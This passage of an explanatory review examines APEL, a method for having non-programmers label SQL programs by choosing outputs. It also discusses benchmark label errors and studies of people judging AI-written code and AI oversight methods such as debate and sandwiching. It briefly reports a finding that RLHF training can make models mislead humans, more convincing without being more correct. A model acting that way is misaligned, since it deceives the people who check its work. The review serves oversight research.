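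The study also did not compare small databases with large ones, which only the simulation did. All the students worked with the fixes for confusing databases, so how much those fixes help people has not been measured.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain a parser on APEL's labels or compare its cost with that of experts. Under their payment terms, twenty units at 15 to 25 dollars each would cost 300 to 500 dollars, or about 1.25 to 2.08 dollars per utterance. This leaves out the expert-written examples, the computing time and the researchers' own work on the interface and video. BIRD cost about 7.66 dollars per pair, but that included work on the databases and harder questions.

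All the annotators were university students, and all the questions were in English. The results may not carry over to other groups.

### Whether better labels would improve a model

Like Spider, other text-to-SQL benchmarks have faulty labels. Jin and Zhu found errors in more than half of the BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow items they audited. To measure the effect on rankings, they checked a random sample of 100 BIRD items, corrected the 48 that needed it, and re-ran 16 text-to-SQL systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% accuracy and from seventh place to joint first. Other systems moved by as many as nine places.

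Many of the errors in that audit would be difficult to catch with APEL. Several BIRD questions about California schools need a filter to exclude school districts, but BIRD's notes describe the relevant column as not useful. APEL removes columns that no candidate mentions, so if the language model also left it out of every candidate, an annotator would never see it. Catching other errors requires specialist knowledge. In Formula 1 results, for example, "+1 Lap" means a driver finished one lap behind the leader, but BIRD's annotators had treated such drivers as not finishing.

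The best evidence on training data comes from BIRD-Platinum, Zhu and Choi's expert-corrected set of BIRD training items. They found at least one error in the question, background notes or SQL of 61.1% of the items. The SQL errors included kinds also found in Spider, such as wrong joins and unhandled ties or missing values. An AI reviewer based on OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, was usually right when it reported an error, but it found only 24.5% of all the errors.

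Zhu and Choi trained the same models on BIRD-Platinum and on the original data. Training Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, on the corrected data raised its accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0 points on two versions of a corrected BIRD test. Training it on the original data lowered its accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points, though that data had 3.8 times as many items. The same research group had helped correct the test, so some of the gain could come from learning the group's conventions. But another model, Qwen3-235B, also did 12 to 14 points better with the corrected data on two versions of Spider 2.0, which a different team labelled.

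These results show that careful expert correction is valuable, but they do not show that APEL's labels would help, because a quarter of those were wrong too. Every wrong label from APEL is a program that the language model itself proposed. In experiments on mathematics, Zhu and Kang found that a model trained on its own wrong answers earned rewards easily by repeating them and explored fewer alternatives. APEL's labels could have a similar effect if developers used them to train the model that proposed the candidates. Zhong and colleagues suggest training on the probabilities of all the candidates instead of only the top choice, which would give doubtful programs less weight, but they did not test this.

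## Later studies of people judging AI-written code, and the case for simpler judgements

In the lecture, Zhong presents APEL as an example of a recipe called "propose and reduce". A language model proposes several answers, and the method reduces checking them to an easier task. For SQL, people check a program's output on a few rows of data instead of checking the program itself.

The lecture also covers other ways to help people check AI. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own answer, such as details missing from a summary. In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person judges the transcript. In decomposition, people check a long piece of work one part at a time. Critique and debate are risky because they require a person to read arguments written by a model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training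 on human approval (RLHF) can make models more convincing without making them more correct. APEL's annotators see only data and possible outputs, with no argument for any of them.

### The sandwiching test

Oversight methods are hard to test on questions that nobody can answer, because nobody can tell whether the method led people to the truth. "Sandwiching" therefore uses a task that experts can already do. The name refers to the AI's ability, which lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Non-experts work with the AI, and experts provide the answers for scoring. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, trace the idea to a 2021 article by Ajeya Cotra and a 2022 paper by Samuel Bowman and colleagues.

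In Zhong's version, non-experts using the method should do better than both the AI alone and non-experts alone. APEL met the first condition, since the students' results with it were 16 points more accurate than Codex's first choices. The study did not measure how non-experts do alone, but people with no experience of SQL would presumably write almost no correct programs, so APEL would easily meet the second condition. Comparing APEL with English paraphrases, which the study did not do, would be a harder test.

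None of the studies below repeats APEL's experiment, but they show how people do when they judge AI's work in other forms.

### Accepting and rejecting tests

TiCoder, the tool closest to APEL, asks programmers about tests, each an input with a proposed output, before showing them any code. In one task from the study, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, and one test paired the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the proposed output 0. If the user accepts a test, TiCoder removes every program that returns something else. It prefers tests that split the remaining programs in half, whereas APEL also considers how probable each program is.

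Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task had one correct program and four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5.

| What participants did | Chose correctly | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
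| Examined all five programs | 40% | 45 |
| Accepted or rejected two tests, then examined the remaining programs | 84% | 28 |
| Supplied the outputs for two tests, then examined the remaining programs | 64% | 30 |

Accepting or rejecting tests more than doubled the success rate. Supplying outputs also raised the average, but that difference was not statistically significant. In the missing-number task, everyone who saw the proposed answer of 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. This supports APEL's choice to offer outputs instead of asking people to work them out.

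People may also find it easy to agree with a proposal that happens to be right. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have accepted a test that wrongly proposed 3 as the output. In another task, though, both tests proposed wrong outputs and all the participants rejected them. APEL reduces the risk of people accepting a wrong output just because it was proposed, by showing the rival outputs together in random order without indicating which one the model ranks highest.

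The setting favoured TiCoder in some ways. A correct program was always on the list, and the researchers picked tests that would each remove one or two faulty programs. The participants could also read and run the code, and they still needed to when choosing a program. In one task, two people answered every test correctly and then chose a faulty program. The study shows that simple questions about behaviour help programmers, but it doesn't show that such questions would be enough for people who can't read code.

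### Repairing a program in parts

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 30 programmers to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for difficult competition problems. In some cases, a model had first split the program into smaller functions and described what each was for. In one problem, the model gave two special cases their own functions, and people quickly noticed that a third special case was missing.

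The 19 less skilled programmers repaired 30% of the programs without this help and 63.3% with it. The 11 experts, who included six medallists from national or international competitions, improved from 56.7% to 90%. The less skilled group did slightly better with help than the experts did without it.

Unlike APEL's study, this one compares non-experts with and without help on the same task. However, the "non-experts" could already solve medium-level programming problems. Splitting a program into functions would probably be little help to someone who can't read the functions.

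Wen and colleagues also measured how helpful each split was instead of relying on their own judgement. They defined the "assistive value" of a split program $A_d$ as

$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \mathrm{eval}(A_d^t)\,dt$$

Here $A_d^t$ is the program after a person has spent time $t$ repairing it, and $\mathrm{eval}$ is the share of tests it passes. The value is high if people repair the program quickly and well. The researchers prompted a model with examples of more and less helpful splits, along with the programmers' comments, to criticise, revise and rank new splits. The resulting splits helped more than those made by a fixed rule that moved every loop and condition into its own function.

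People correctly predicted which of two splits would be more helpful 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-3.5 reached 62.5% after seeing examples of past repairs. APEL may have a similar problem, because its designers used their own judgement and the number of records to decide which databases would be easy to read. They could instead measure how quickly and accurately people answer questions about different databases, and train the search on the results.

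### Explanations in plain English

Another option is to hide the code and explain it in words. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with marketing and sales professionals who had no professional experience in programming or data science. The participants read explanations of eight analyses that a Llama 3.1 model had run on a fictional television company's sales data. The researchers had checked that the explanations matched the code. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list any flaws, and offered bonuses to the best performers.

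The 10 people in the first survey did not find any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some serious ones. One analysis was supposed to find the effect of the best price between 800 and 1,200 dollars, but it tested only 1,000, which half the participants noticed. Another looked for the causes of sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most people missed this, although spotting it required knowledge of marketing, not statistics.

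In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu laid out the explanations as clearly separated steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing analysis in this form noticed its flaw. The new layout did not substantially help people notice any other flaw. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed the pricing flaw, though people found more flaws in four of the other analyses.

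These results support APEL's designers' doubts about English paraphrases, but the studies are only loosely comparable. Virk and Liu's participants had to find flaws, including omissions, in a long explanation without knowing where to look, while APEL's students only had to choose from a short list. One of Virk and Liu's participants, a chief marketing officer, complained that there was "no data or illustration to back up the results". A table of predicted sales at several prices might have made the pricing flaw obvious, but the surveys did not include one.

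### Looking at the finished output

People can also miss errors even when they see a program's output. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, asked 18 people who work with geographic data to recreate maps from a newspaper. Half were experienced programmers and half were near-novices, many of whom were expert map-makers. Each person used GitHub Copilot with GPT-5, which writes code from written requests, and two versions of cartokit, a tool that writes code as the user changes settings on a map. Everyone succeeded with both versions of cartokit, but only nine succeeded with Copilot, four of them near-novices.

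Participants mostly judged the programs by looking at the maps. This worked poorly when an error produced a believable map. One experienced programmer, using the version of cartokit that also accepts written requests, asked for a map coloured by the Democrats' lead. The model coloured it by total votes instead, and the participant didn't notice. For more than half the participants, Copilot also wrote programs that showed no map at all. With no map to judge, near-novices could only tell Copilot that the code didn't work.

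APEL discards programs that fail to run, and its annotators see the results of competing programs together. Seeing a map coloured by lead beside one coloured by total votes would probably have made the mistake easier to catch. Output questions may therefore help annotators as much by letting them compare results as by showing them results.

Newer AI systems need less help with such tasks. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the three newspaper map tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8. It completed two without help and the third after two corrections. Blank maps should become rarer as agents improve, but people will still have to notice when a believable map shows the wrong thing.

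### Asking what the user wants

*Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for clarifying unclear requests. The system finds where candidate SQL programs differ and asks the user about the differences. If a user asks for employees who joined "after 2020", it may ask whether that includes people who joined during 2020. Like APEL, it chooses the question with the highest expected information gain.

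On 290 Spider questions where the language model had low confidence, this method reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with 70.1% when the system chose at random what to ask the user. The researchers simulated the users' answers and did not test the system with people.

A clarifying question works well if the user knows the answer. For "houses or apartments with more than 1 room", the person who wrote the request can say whether the condition applies to houses, but APEL's annotators could not, because they had not written the requests. Clarifying questions are less useful for a fault like the one in the cat-and-dog program. A user who is asked whether to compare first names or student numbers may not see why it matters, but the example of two students called Alex makes it clear.

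Zhou and colleagues apply a similar idea to planning websites. Their system, Scalable Interactive Oversight, breaks a project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. Users can also say they don't know or don't care. The system revises the remaining questions after each group of answers, then writes a document describing what the website should do.

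With GPT-5, these documents met 67.0% of the requirements in a hidden target, compared with 50.3% after an ordinary conversation. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, simulated the user. For the section on the website's main functions, Zhou and colleagues measured the effects of two parts of the method separately. Asking simpler questions raised the score from 57.6% to 62.3%. Most of the improvement came from using each answer to revise the tree, which raised the score further, to 74.0%.

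Only one real non-expert used the system, on 10 projects, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions. AI and human judges also scored finished websites built with and without the method. With the method, the AI judge's score rose from 33.8% to 65.6%, but the human judges' score rose only from 45.3% to 52.0%. The human judges scored only websites that ran successfully, so the two comparisons are not exactly alike. Even so, the small gain in human scores is a reason for caution about results that rely on simulated users and AI judges.

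### Objections to applying APEL more widely

APEL cannot expose an error shared by every candidate. If all the candidates return the same wrong output on every database, no question has any information gain, so APEL never asks one. Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization* that TiCoder has a related problem, because finding points of disagreement requires a varied sample of possible programs, which becomes resource-intensive for large pieces of software.

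Drawing candidates from several models could help, provided the models make different mistakes. APEL could also show the annotator an occasional question when all the candidates agree, and send the utterance to an expert if the annotator answers "none of the above". These remedies would catch some shared errors, but not those that appear only on databases the search never tries.

People also object that a program may work on small examples and fail on others. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a company post about the same project as Zhu and Choi's paper, gives an example. The question was how much a customer spent on an average book order. A faulty program averaged the prices of individual books, but it returned the right answer because each order in the database contained one book. A database with a two-book order would have exposed the mistake. Carefully chosen examples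 catch errors that a large but arbitrary database misses, though they cannot prove that a program is always right.

The alternative is to write a rule that must hold for every input and have a computer prove that the program obeys it, but then someone has to check the rule. Lahiri describes a rule GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The rule required every element in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", although a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Automated checks against concrete examples revealed the gap, so examples can help even when the aim is to guarantee something about all inputs.

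Many programs also have effects that a small table can't show. The SQL queries APEL handles read a database and return a result. Other programs send messages, change stored records or respond to several users at once, and their behaviour can depend on timing. An annotator could compare a table before and after a simple change, but Lahiri lists side effects, changing state and simultaneous activity among the unsolved problems. APEL's results offer little guidance for such programs.

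People can't judge a program's efficiency or readability from its outputs. Two programs can return identical answers even if one takes a hundred times longer. A computer can time both programs without asking anyone, but judging whether the code is clear enough to maintain still requires a programmer.

### What stronger models change

Language models now write SQL much better than Codex did. According to Thinking Machines, the top score on the BIRD leaderboard rose from just under 70% in 2024 to 82% in 2026. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 score in the mid-80s, and humans score 92.96%. The model that Zhu and Choi trained on corrected data reached 91.37% with one attempt, and 92.97% when it chose the most common result from 16 attempts. Those two scores come from a corrected version of a BIRD test set, so they are only roughly comparable with the human score.

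A stronger seed parser should put a correct program on APEL's candidate list more often, but it also leaves people less room to improve on its first choice. In the human study, perfect answers could have raised Codex's accuracy by 29 percentage points. If the parser's first choice is already right 91% of the time, people can add at most nine.

People would also have to be more accurate to improve on a stronger model. Suppose the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.91 and one alternative 0.09. APEL's usual threshold is 0.9, so it would accept the first choice without asking anyone. If it did ask, and an annotator with the students' 72% accuracy chose the alternative's output from four options, the alternative's probability would rise to only about 0.43, assuming that mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. A second such annotator would have to agree to make the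 alternative more likely than the first choice, which would raise its probability to about 0.85.

Asking people to choose the correct output could still catch some of the remaining errors. In a pilot analysis by Thinking Machines, 24.2% of the model's failures came from ignoring information supplied with the question. In one example, a note defined "sodium-free" as containing no sodium, but the program accepted any recipe with less than 5 units. That program and the correct one would give different outputs on a table that included a recipe with 3 units, and a non-programmer who had read the note could choose the right output.
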